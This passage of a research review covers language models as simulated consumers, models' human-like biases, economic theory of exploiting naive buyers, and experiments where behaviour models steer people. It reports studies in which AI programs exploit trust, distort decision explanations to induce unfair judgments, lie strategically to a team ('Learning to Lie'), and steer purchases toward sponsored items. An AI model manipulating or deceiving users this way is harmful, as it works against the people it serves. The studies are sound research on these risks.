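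When the researchers asked the models directly for a number, the models nearly always answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. So the researchers had the models write a sentence or two about whether they would buy the product. A second program converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared it with five reference statements, from very unlikely to very likely to buy. The closer the text was to a statement, the more probability the corresponding rating received.

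Maier and colleagues measured how well the simulated shoppers ranked the products and how closely the distribution of their ratings matched people's, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and method | Ranking, relative to people | Match of distributions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct number | About 80% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o, written answer | About 90% | 0.88 |
| Gemini, written answer | About 90% | 0.80 |
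| Gemini, written answer, no demographic details | About 50% | 0.91 |

When asked directly for numerical ratings, GPT-4o ranked the products fairly well but got the distribution of ratings badly wrong. Gemini, when given no demographic details, matched the distribution best because it rated nearly everything highly, as people do, but it ranked the products worst because it barely distinguished between them.

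The researchers repeatedly split the human participants into two halves and calculated how well the halves agreed on the products. The 90% figure means that the simulated shoppers agreed with people 90% as well as the two halves agreed with each other, not that the models predicted 90% of answers. This is a sensible standard, since even a second human survey would not have matched the first perfectly.

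The method may not work as well for other products. The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they suspect it works for products like toothpaste because people discuss them so much online. The simulated shoppers reproduced differences by age and income fairly well, but not differences by gender or region. All of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive or PyMC Labs, a data-science consultancy.

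Saying you would buy a product is also different from buying it. The products were only ideas, so a participant could give one a 5 without paying anything or giving up another product. The average rating was 4.0 out of 5, but few companies can expect most people who see a new product to buy it. A simulator that matched these answers perfectly would copy any exaggeration in them. The models rated unattractive products lower than people did. That counts as an error when the survey is the standard, but the lower ratings might be closer to actual sales, which could only be checked with sales data.

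### Whether the mistakes are the same

Stamatogiannakis, Ghodsinia and colleagues (2025), in *How human is the machine?*, ran ten experiments on well-documented biases, with 66,000 conversations in all. They found that the models differed from people in four ways. Sometimes the models showed a weaker bias or none, sometimes a stronger one, and sometimes the opposite one. Their answers were also inconsistent over time, between models and between independent studies.

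Suppose an anchor moves people's estimates by 20 points. A model's estimates might move by 5 points, by 40, or by 20 in the wrong direction. A policy tester who has compared the model with people once can correct for any of these errors, as long as the error stays the same. An inconsistent model is worse, because last month's correction may not work this month.

The best-documented error is that models predict people will be more rational than they are. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. People's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option of higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that option, but only 0.61 with what people chose. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to people, at 0.64. Without step-by-step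 reasoning, the predictions were less rational but noisier, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. GPT-4o's predictions came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

The same researchers found that people make a similar error about each other. In a separate task, people and models saw what somebody had chosen and inferred what that person liked. People tend to assume that others choose rationally when they make these inferences, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with theirs at 0.97. Simulated customers may seem realistic to a product manager because the manager also expects customers to be more rational than they are.

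Experiments in operations management, where participants make forecasts or decide how much stock to order, had similar results. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models overreacted and underreacted to news in the same situations as people, but to a different degree, and their decisions were on average closer to optimal than people's.

A model can match people's average choices for different reasons. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and models on tasks where they learn from the results of earlier choices. The models' overall choice rates resembled people's, but the models' choices depended very heavily on the most recent results, a pattern people did not show. The match could therefore disappear if the same wins and losses came in a different order.

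*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) looked for such hidden differences in shopping. It tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on choices between a standard and a premium version of 100 products. Some prompts presented the purchase as a treat and others as a practical errand. According to the theory it tested, people who see a product as a luxury pay more attention to its quality and less to its price, so they choose the premium version more often.

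All 12 models chose the premium product more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was an errand, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. The researchers then varied prices and qualities to find out why, using the ten models that allowed it. The model became both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. In 12%, both changed in the wrong direction. A shop could use these models to predict that a "treat yourself" banner will sell more fancy jam, and still be wrong about how many customers a price rise would drive away. The researchers compared the models' choices with a theory and earlier research, and did not put the same questions to people.

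### Predicting a bias during a conversation

Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested both people and language models in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. They had 1,648 people talk to a chatbot and then make one of six classic decisions, three about framing and three about the status quo. In half of the conversations, the chatbot asked easy questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. The others required people to compare several artists' fees and ratings and remember the details.

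The demanding conversation made people more susceptible to framing in two of the three problems. In a version of the Asian Disease problem, the effect size rose from 0.21 to 0.73, where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.8 as large. The conversation made no clear difference to status quo bias, which was strong in two problems and absent in the third.

Pilli and Nallur then gave models a participant's demographic details and the conversation so far, and asked them to predict the participant's decision. They tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, smaller versions of both, and three open models. The models had mixed success predicting individual decisions, although including the conversation improved the predictions in several cases. Across the whole group, the predictions showed the same biases as the participants' decisions, and the demanding conversation strengthened the biases in both. The GPT-4.1 models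 did better than GPT-5 and the open models.

The six decisions came from published experiments, so the models' training data may have included the typical results. But no published experiment contains these participants' conversations. A sales chatbot has this kind of record of its customers. If such predictions also work for real purchases, the chatbot's owner could make an offer when a tired customer is most likely to misjudge it. A bank could use the same prediction to postpone a decision until the customer has rested.

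### Whether more capable models err more like people

Whether a model makes the same mistakes as people depends partly on how developers turn it into a chatbot. They first train it on text, which produces a base model. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions, reason and give correct answers. This makes the model a better assistant, but it may also remove human mistakes that the base model had learned.

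*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the Centaur paper, tested this on a larger collection of experiments, with 208,021 participants. Base models predicted people's choices better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. In the Qwen family, newer base models predicted people better than older ones, but post-training also worsened predictions more, by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. These differences are small, but they suggest that newer models contain more information about human behaviour while their post-trained versions use less of it.

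Post-training doesn't always have this effect. The effect depends on whether the training rewards correct answers or the answers people give. Extra training on human choices improved Centaur's predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether post-training helps a model predict people depends on the situation. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in bargaining and other games with several rounds. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the post-trained model was the better predictor about four times as often as the base model in games with a single round, and about twice as often in choices between lotteries. Shapira and colleagues suggest that post-trained models predict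 what people approve of, which works for simple decisions but not once people start to bluff, retaliate or hold grudges. By this reasoning, a chatbot might predict a first purchase quite well and a long dispute over a refund badly.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues, who found a loss in every area they examined, but the two teams used different measures. Binz and colleagues used the penalty from Centaur's training, which is severe for overconfident predictions, while Shapira and colleagues compared the lottery predictions with the share of people who chose each option.

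In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 older models six questions about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and ten about beliefs, such as judgments of probability. Larger and newer models answered the preference questions more like people but the belief questions more rationally. On preferences, Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one question and Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

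In Liu and Geng's study, by contrast, more capable models treated gambles more rationally. The correlation with expected value rose from 0.57 for the smallest model to 0.94 for GPT-4o. The results may differ because Bini and colleagues used famous questions, whose typical answers a larger model is more likely to have learned, while Liu, Geng and colleagues used thousands of obscure ones and had the models reason before answering.

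Newer models did not generally do better. Peng and colleagues also built twins with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and neither beat GPT-4.1 overall. In the shopping experiments by Sun and colleagues, the largest Gemma 3 model reacted about three times as strongly to the treat and errand prompts as the smallest, but the larger Qwen 3 models reacted less than the smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make the models' responses more human either.

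More capable chatbots generally make fewer human mistakes on questions with a correct answer, but the evidence on matters of taste is divided. These findings apply to chatbots as companies sell them. A developer who wants a model to make human mistakes can start from a base model or train on human choices. Companies often keep their base models private, so they may be able to predict people better than outside researchers can with the public chatbot.

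### What low fidelity means for each use

A poor simulator makes exploitation less profitable but does not prevent it. Suppose a seller wants to find the half of its customers who are most susceptible to a misleading offer. If predictions and susceptibility both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 between them, as in the American twin studies, would put about 56% of customers in the correct half, compared with 50% by guessing. The German correlation of 0.59 would put about 70% in the correct half. Even the six-point advantage might cover the cost of sending a million emails, though it would not cover the cost of a salesperson's visit.

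An adviser with the same weak predictions would warn many people who don't need a warning and miss many who do. Each warning does little harm, but customers may learn to ignore them.

A policy tester is in a worse position than the seller, because the seller can learn from each sale while the tester has no way to correct a forecast until the policy is in force. Overly rational simulated customers can make the tester underestimate or overestimate a policy. If they already know about a hidden fee, a label that discloses it will seem useless. If the label is long and complicated, they will read it and do the sums, so it will seem to work better than it would with real people.

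If a simulator's results vary too little between customers, they can hide the people a policy is meant to protect. Suppose a fee costs 5% of customers $40 each and everyone else nothing, which averages $2 per customer. A simulator with the right average but no variation would show every customer losing $2, and a regulator might reasonably decide to leave the fee alone.

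## Economic theory: when predicting consumers' mistakes harms them

A seller who predicts a customer's mistake will not always profit from it, because a rival may offer a better deal or the customer may recognize that the offer is a bad one. Economists study these possibilities using simple market models with explicit assumptions. These models can show how a harm would arise, but not how large or common it is in real markets.

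### Products that look better than they are

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, imagine an online platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or worthless, and the user finds out only by using it. A good product never gives a bad experience, while a worthless one eventually does. But some worthless products are "glossy", meaning that attractive packaging, delayed costs or some other feature hides their faults for a while, so the user has no bad experiences with them at first.

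Before AI, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform learns this from data on similar users. It charges the most the user is willing to pay, which is the value of a good product multiplied by the probability the user assigns to this product being good.

Suppose that out of every four products, two are good and worth $30 a month, one is worthless and plain, and one is worthless and glossy. The user pays $15 a month, which is a fair price on average before AI. A platform that knows which product is glossy can avoid it, so the user gets a good product two times out of three and receives $20 of value on average for $15. The platform can instead steer the user towards the glossy product, meaning that it chooses what the user sees in order to bring about a particular choice. The user then pays $15 for nothing.

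The more profitable strategy depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off within days, the user soon stops paying for the glossy product, so the platform earns more from a plain one that will probably never disappoint. AI then benefits both the user and the platform. If the gloss lasts for years, the glossy product is the safer source of income, because a plain one might disappoint next week. Each month without a bad experience also makes the user more confident, so the platform can raise the price, in this example from $15 towards $20. AI then harms the user more than it benefits the platform.

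A wider range of products makes lasting gloss more harmful. In the example, a platform with two products has at least one glossy product 44% of the time, and a platform with ten has one 94% of the time. Makhdoumi explains in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that when the user finally sees through a glossy product, the platform can move on to the next. This result also requires the user to start with similar opinions of all the products. Otherwise, the platform might have to sell the glossy one at a steep discount.

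The same economists' longer working paper, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), proves that users gain if gloss fades fast enough and lose if it fades slowly enough. It doesn't estimate either speed for real products, so a regulator can't use the theory to decide whether a three-month teaser rate on a credit card counts as long-lasting gloss. The results still hold with some errors in the platform's predictions, which matters because models often predict individuals poorly.

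This result depends on one mistake by the user, who never considers why the platform recommended a product. The user weighs their own experiences perfectly and even allows for the chance that the product is glossy. Acemoglu and colleagues note that a more suspicious user could treat any unexpected recommendation as a sign of manipulation. The platform would then be unable to use its extra information at all, which would protect the user from glossy products but also end the helpful recommendations.

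The theory covers only one platform. Makhdoumi suggests that competition could make matters worse, because a user who joins several platforms gives each of them data it can use to exploit that user, but the model does not show this. Economists have studied competition more thoroughly in markets with hidden prices.

### Hidden prices and the curse of debiasing

The economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1995 that competition should eliminate hidden charges, because an honest firm could win customers by telling them what its rivals' products really cost. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) showed why this may not work. One of its examples is the printer market, where the ink used over a printer's lifetime can cost ten times as much as the printer. In one survey, only 3% of owners said they had known the cost of printing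 when they bought their printer.

Suppose a printer costs $50 to supply, and its cartridges cost $10 to supply and sell for $40. Half of the buyers are naive, which in economic models means they do not foresee a hidden cost or their own future behaviour. They choose the cheapest printer and then find that they need the cartridges. The other half are careful buyers who expect the high cartridge price and avoid it, perhaps by printing at work.

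The cartridges bring in a profit of $30 from each naive buyer, or $15 per customer on average. Competing sellers use this money to cut the price of the printer, which falls to

50 − 0.5 × (40 − 10) = $35.

Each naive buyer pays $75 in total, and each careful buyer pays $35. The sellers make $15 on each naive buyer and lose $15 on each careful one, so competition leaves them with no profit overall. Naive buyers are still exploited, but the money goes to the careful buyers.

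Now suppose an honest rival sells the printer for $50 and the cartridges for $10, and advertises the total of $60. This would save a naive buyer $15. But a buyer who has understood the advertisement can do better by getting the $35 printer and avoiding the cartridges. If avoiding them takes $12 worth of trouble, the total cost is $47. The honest seller therefore educates its rivals' customers without winning any of them. Gabaix and Laibson call this the curse of debiasing, and it persists even if advertising is free.

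The result holds only if buyers can avoid the extra charge cheaply and enough of them are naive. A seller could instead price the cartridges just under $12, so that everyone buys them, and make almost $2 per customer. The hidden price brings in $15 per customer, and it stays more profitable as long as at least about one buyer in 15 is naive.

Buyers may also learn from experience. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that customers pay less in such bank fees the longer they have had their account. They expect each charge to become better known and cheaper over time, but note that new customers keep arriving, people forget, and firms invent new charges.

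### When sellers can tell who is naive

So far the sellers have had to offer everyone the same price. Suppose they all now get a behaviour model that identifies naive buyers perfectly. Each naive buyer brings in a $30 profit on cartridges, so rivals competing for these buyers cut the price of the printer to $20. Naive buyers gain from being identified, because they now pay 20 + 40 = $60, which is what the two products cost to supply. Careful buyers lose their discount and also pay $60 for both, compared with $47 before, including the trouble.

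Naive buyers would not gain if only one seller could identify them. That seller has no rivals for these customers, so it can leave the printer at $35, make $15 on each naive buyer, and charge careful buyers enough to cover the cost of serving them. Johnen (2015) analysed a market in which firms learn which of their own customers are naive, and found that this private knowledge weakens competition. Consumers as a group did better under a policy that disclosed the customer information to all firms. This result counts against keeping customer data private as a way to protect naive customers.

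Weak predictions make much less difference. If sellers sorted only 56% of customers correctly, as they might with predictions like those of the American digital twins, competition would set the printer's price at $33.20 for the group that appears naive and $36.80 for the other group, instead of $35 for everyone. If only one seller had the predictions and kept the price at $35, it would make an average of $1.80 on each customer who appears naive, compared with $15 if the predictions were perfect.

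The printer example also assumes that the hidden price stays at $40. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, allow it to change. They describe a bank whose customers all find overdrafts useful but use them less as the fee rises. Naive customers also mistakenly overdraw by an extra $2. A higher fee earns the bank more from these mistakes, but it makes the account less attractive to everyone. If the bank knows that a customer is naive, it can be certain of the extra income, so it raises the fee.

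The table shows what happens under perfect competition if half the customers are naive. The benefit is the account's value to the customer minus all charges.

| | Banks can't tell who is naive | Banks can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Fee per dollar overdrawn, naive customers | $1 | $2 |
| Fee per dollar overdrawn, careful customers | $1 | $0 |
| Benefit to a naive customer | $3.50 | $3.00 |
| Benefit to a careful customer | $5.50 | $5.00 |
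| Banks' profit | $0 | $0 |

The predictions leave every customer 50 cents worse off, and the banks gain nothing. Careful customers lose the discount that naive customers had been paying for. Naive customers no longer pay for that discount, but the higher fee costs them more than they save.

Heidhues and Kőszegi prove that this kind of sorting never benefits everyone. Under competition, careful buyers lose whenever sellers recognise them as careful. Naive buyers may gain or lose, depending on how sharply the hidden charge rises once sellers know who they are. The effect on society depends on what the hidden charge wastes. In the printer market, the charge wastes careful buyers' effort, which perfect sorting makes unnecessary. In the bank example, it discourages useful overdrafts, and sorting increases the total loss.

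The reason for a customer's behaviour also affects the price. Customers who overdraw more because they value the convenience would pay more for the account itself, so a bank without rivals would charge them a higher account fee and a lower overdraft fee. Naive customers don't expect to overdraw so much, so they wouldn't accept a higher account fee. A seller therefore needs to predict what customers will agree to at the start and what they will do later. In 2017 Heidhues and Kőszegi found little direct evidence that firms sorted customers by naivety, although they thought it likely because firms had the incentive and the data.

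### Gym members' forecasts and visits

Gym records show how far customers' expectations can be from their later behaviour. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied three years of contracts and daily visits for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members could pay a monthly fee until they cancelled, pay for a year in advance, or pay by the visit.

Members who chose a monthly contract costing more than $70 visited the club an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid over $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. About 80% of monthly members would have saved money by paying for each visit. The average loss over a membership was about $600, out of roughly $1,400 paid.

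Overoptimistic forecasts could explain this. Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month, but the actual average was 4.17. If they had gone 9.5 times, the standard monthly fee of $85 would have come to about $9 per visit, slightly cheaper than the pass, and the contract would have been reasonable. Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym* describes a later experiment with 836 new members, who predicted three visits a week on average. After eight weeks they were going about once a week, and gift cards of $30 or $60 for going nine times in six weeks made no significant difference.

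Members also misjudged how soon they would cancel. On average, more than two full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract. Monthly members were 17% more likely than annual members to stay for over a year, even though they paid extra to be able to leave at any time. The monthly contract continued until the member cancelled, while the annual one expired automatically.

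Other explanations are possible. Some people may dislike paying for each visit, or may choose a flat fee to push themselves to exercise, in which case part of the $600 bought something they wanted. Others may have forgotten to cancel. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence about future self-control or efficiency is the simplest explanation for the whole pattern, but they accept that pressure from gym staff could explain most of it.

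Competition had not solved the problem. Ownership of American health clubs was unusually spread out, and 82 of the 97 clubs that the researchers surveyed around Boston let people pay by the visit. But members who wrongly expected to go twice a week saw no reason to choose this cheaper option. The clubs didn't need AI to profit from this mistake, because so many members made it that the clubs could offer everyone the same contract. Predicting each customer's mistakes would add more to profits where only some customers make the mistake, or where different customers make different ones.

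### The argument about algorithmic harm

In *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets*, Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen (2023) argue that when sellers can make such predictions about each customer, algorithms tend to help buyers who are well informed and rational, and to harm those who lack information or have behavioural biases. An algorithm might tell a person with diabetes about a health product that suits them, or offer someone a lower price on a product they couldn't otherwise afford. But it might also find people who overestimate a product's benefits, and sell them something useless or overcharge them for something useful.

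Much of the argument depends on the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer believes it is worth. Suppose four people are considering an extended warranty. Without an algorithm, the shop charges everyone $60, but with one, it charges each person $5 less than the most they would pay.

| Buyer | Believes it is worth | It is really worth | Result at $60 | Personal price | Result at personal price |
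|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $100 | $100 | Gains $40 | $95 | Gains $5 |
| Ben | $100 | $30 | Loses $30 | $95 | Loses $65 |
| Carla | $40 | $40 | Doesn't buy | $35 | Gains $5 |
| Dan | $40 | $10 | Doesn't buy | $35 | Loses $25 |

Ben and Dan overestimate how often the product breaks down. Ben now pays more for his mistake, and Dan makes a mistake he would not have made at the old price. The algorithm only predicted how much each would pay, so a shop could exploit customers' mistakes without anyone deciding to.

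In Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), Bar-Gill defends charging people according to their wealth or how much they like a product, because it allows more people to buy. He thinks charging them more for a stronger bias harms them significantly more. The distinction is reasonable, but the example shows that informed, rational consumers don't always benefit from personal prices. Carla gains, while Ana loses $35 to the shop. A rival could win back both Ana and Ben by offering them the $60 price again, but Ben would still lose $30, because competition lowers the price without correcting his belief.

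Neither theory alone nor a record of purchases shows how many customers are like Ben and how many are like Carla. Bar-Gill and colleagues also warn that the harm may fall disproportionately on groups such as women and people of colour. This would happen if those groups knew less about a product or were more prone to the relevant bias, which researchers would have to check in each market.

Bar-Gill and Sunstein's 2025 book *Algorithmic Harm* applies the argument to AI more broadly. In their 2026 response to the book's critics, also titled *Algorithmic Harm*, they discuss the benefits of personalised offers and the drawbacks of forbidding them. A ban on personal prices, for example, would protect Dan but leave Carla without her warranty. Their preferred remedies include making algorithms more transparent and having regulators police their design, which raises legal questions of its own.

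### The same predictions in the buyer's hands

Another response is to give buyers predictions of their own. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, argues that when a market harms consumers, policymakers should consider whether another business or organisation could help, and remove legal or technical obstacles in its way, before regulating the seller. A consumer agent, in this sense, is any market actor that helps consumers, and it could be software.

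Such an agent could use the same behaviour model as the seller. It could tell a new gym member that similar people go about four times a month, so a ten-visit pass would probably cost about $43 a month instead of $70 or more. It could warn Ben that he is overestimating how often the product breaks down. It could remind people about the cartridges before they buy a printer.

An independent agent also avoids the curse of debiasing, because it doesn't need to sell the printer. A naive buyer who learns to avoid the cartridges saves $28 ($75 minus $47), and the agent could charge part of that as a fee. But naive buyers don't know they have a problem, so most of those who sign up may already be careful. An agent that takes commission from sellers instead would have the same reason as the platform in Acemoglu's model to recommend glossy products.

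Even a good agent can have side effects if it reaches only some buyers. Suppose that it teaches half of the naive buyers to avoid the cartridges, so that a quarter of all buyers are still naive. There is now less cartridge profit to pay for the discount, and the price of the printer rises to

50 − 0.25 × (40 − 10) = $42.50.

The buyers the agent reached are better off than before, with a total cost of $54.50 including their inconvenience. The buyers it missed now pay $82.50 instead of $75.

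## Laboratory experiments: steering people with a model of their choices

In these economic models, sellers can profit from predictions about a customer. Experiments can test whether a program can do the same with real people. In the most direct ones, researchers train a behaviour model on people's choices, let a second program search for ways to influence that model, and then try those methods on new people.

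### A choice between two squares

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used this method in three games. In the first, a player chooses between two squares 100 times. After each choice the player sees a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, a steering program sets whether each square will pay out on that turn. Its goal is to get the player to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible. The program has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, so it can't steer the player by giving the target more rewards.

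The rule has a loophole, because a reward counts as placed even if the player picks the other square and never sees it. Suppose a player has chosen the target several times in a row, and the behaviour model predicts a 90% chance that they will choose it again. Placing a reward on the other square uses up one of that square's 25 rewards, and the player has only a 10% chance of finding it.

Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without a steering program. Like Centaur, the network learned to predict a person's next choice from the game so far. The steering program then practised against this simulated player for hundreds of thousands of training steps, which would have taken too long with people. Then 157 new people played against the steering program. The network tracked each person's choices during the game, and the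 steering program used this to decide where to place the rewards.

The new players chose the target 70% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player. Because the squares had equal rewards, a player with no preference would choose the target 50% of the time. The effect on the new players was therefore 20 percentage points, about three quarters of the 26.4 points in the simulation.

The researchers ran further simulations to find out how the program did this. It usually began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player was choosing the target consistently, the program rewarded it only occasionally, and used up the other square's rewards on turns when the player chose the target. If the player switched to the other square, the program briefly rewarded the target more often again. Some simulated players tended to return to the target after trying the other square without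 success. With these players, the program placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

### Causing errors and winning trust

The second game tested attention. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare symbol appeared in 10% of the 350 turns. The steering program could change only the order of the symbols, and it had no information about the individual player. It put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people in the training data had made more mistakes. The 139 people who played this version averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

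The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. People played the investor and a program played the trustee. The behaviour model was built from the choices of 232 people whose trustee had repaid them at random.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to earn as much as possible. Without being programmed to do so, it learned to repay generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and return nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the random trustee. Its strategy resembles a teaser rate on a credit card, or the glossy products in Acemoglu's model.

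The researchers trained another trustee to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. For example, if the investor sent 10 of the 20 units, the trustee received 30 and returned about a third, which left both players with roughly 20. It also made high repayments early on, but to encourage investments large enough to share. The gap between the players' earnings was significantly smaller than with either of the other trustees. The researchers used the same behaviour model as before and changed only the goal.

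The trust game is the closest of the three to exploitation. In the first game, the two squares carried equal rewards, so choosing the target more often was not obviously a mistake. That game shows that a program can steer people, but steering them towards an equally good option does them little harm.

### Whether the behaviour model was necessary

A clever person might have steered the players just as well without a behaviour model. A later competition with 3,521 participants and the same rule of 25 rewards per square allows a rough comparison. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their winning entry in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They designed it by hand, based on the idea that people like regular patterns. It gave rewards on the target square at regular, slowly lengthening intervals. If the player tried the other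 square, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only when the player went back to the target.

Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as in the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were different, but a good psychological idea seems to have worked as well as a trained model in this game. The advantage of a trained model is that it doesn't need a new idea for each task. Dezfouli and colleagues used the same general method for all three of their games.

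Steering also reduced the players' rewards in the competition. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the squares found an average of 28 rewards, while the rest found 24.6, a difference worth about three cents. A player choosing at random would expect 25 rewards.

A behaviour model is useful only if it describes the right people. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* tested this on a simulated player that followed a standard learning formula, using schedules that placed the rewards in advance. A schedule designed around the correct formula led the player to choose the target 64% of the time. A simple schedule based on general principles achieved 55%, and one designed around the wrong formula only 53%. Dezfouli and colleagues got a similar result when they tried a program trained for human players on a player simulated with a standard learning formula. The simulated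 player chose the target only 55.2% of the time.

### Altered explanations

The next experiment is closer to real decisions. Many decision support programs explain a recommendation by scoring how strongly each fact about a case counted for or against it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) tested whether someone could steer people by changing only these scores. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, or whether a text was toxic. They saw the AI system's recommendation and explanation before making the final decision.

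Li and Yin collected decisions from 42 to 80 people per task and trained a small neural network to predict them from the facts of the case, the recommendation and the explanation. A second program then adjusted the explanation's scores in small steps until the network predicted the decision the researchers wanted, while keeping a total that supported the recommendation. The method did not require access to the AI system itself. Suppose the AI system predicts a high income because of education (+0.4) and occupation (+0.3), despite short working hours (−0.1), for a total of +0.6. An altered explanation might change occupation to −0.2, which lowers the total to +0.1. This still points to a high income, but much less convincingly.

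The researchers used the same behaviour models to try to make decisions less fair in one version of the experiment and more accurate in another. In the harmful version, they altered the explanations to encourage participants, for instance, to predict high incomes for men and low ones for women, or to predict that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. In the helpful version, they tried to steer participants towards a statistical combination of the AI system's recommendation and people's independent judgments, which is often better than either alone.

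The table compares the altered explanations with those from SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for producing such scores. Fairness here means participants make each kind of error equally often for both groups. In the reoffending task, for example, a false positive is a wrong prediction that someone will reoffend.

| Task | Accuracy of the behaviour model | Harmful version: less fair? | Helpful version: more accurate? |
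|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 74% | Yes, in false positives (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Reoffending | 79% | Yes, in false positives (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| Biased text | 65% | Yes, in false negatives (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Toxic text | 76% | Possibly, in false positives (p < 0.1) | No clear difference |

A low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the difference may still be small. The helpful version may have failed on toxic texts because participants with ordinary explanations already got more than 80% of them right.

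The model for biased texts predicted only 65% of decisions correctly in a task with two possible answers, but the alterations still worked in both directions. So a behaviour model does not have to be very accurate to be useful for steering. However, Li and Yin did not test explanations distorted by hand or at random, so some of the effect might have occurred without a behaviour model.

Participants generally did not notice anything wrong. They rated the altered explanations about as useful, transparent and easy to understand as the ordinary ones. In the harmful version of the toxic text task, however, they trusted the AI system significantly less than participants who saw LIME explanations did. These ratings are an indirect test of whether people noticed the alterations, since each participant saw only one kind of explanation.

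Ordinary explanations also vary so much that a false one need not stand out. In the reoffending task, the correlation between an explanation's total score and the AI system's prediction was 0.97 for SHAP but only 0.40 for LIME. The harmful explanations, at 0.38, were about as consistent as LIME's. (A decision aid can also give biased advice when nobody has tampered with it.)

### A misleading teammate

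An AI system can also influence how much the members of a group trust each other and the system. In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, the students answered a question separately, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed it. They then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever answered correctly.

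For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time. After that, it tried to lower the team's score. The team would soon have stopped trusting it if it had always been wrong, so it used a behaviour model to choose when to lie. When it lied, it gave the same answer as the team's best player so far, if that answer was wrong.

The researchers compared two behaviour models. One was a formula from psychology, in which trust depends on how often the assistant has been right and wrong:

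average trust = (1 + a × right answers) ÷ (2 + a × right answers + b × wrong answers),

where a and b set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. For the game, the researchers extended this formula to divide trust among all the team's members. The other model was a neural network that learned from data how teams divided their points.

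Scores fell significantly more with the neural-network assistant than with the one that used the formula (p < 0.05). They fell significantly below their earlier level in the 13 teams that played with the neural network (p < 0.01). They also fell in the 12 teams whose assistant used the formula, but not significantly (p = 0.12).

The better model may not explain this difference, because the assistants also differed in other ways. The assistant with the formula planned the whole game in advance and aimed to widen the gap between the team's score with and without an assistant. The assistant with the neural network looked only five rounds ahead and aimed for the lowest possible score. The experiment also had no assistant that lied at random for comparison, and any assistant that gives more wrong answers will lower a team's score somewhat. The teams learned to distrust the assistant, but Musaffar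 and colleagues conclude that this happened too late to prevent the harm.

### Chatbots that steer purchases

Unlike these experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) involved shopping. In it, 2,012 people who regularly read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, while others talked to a chatbot based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as "sponsored".

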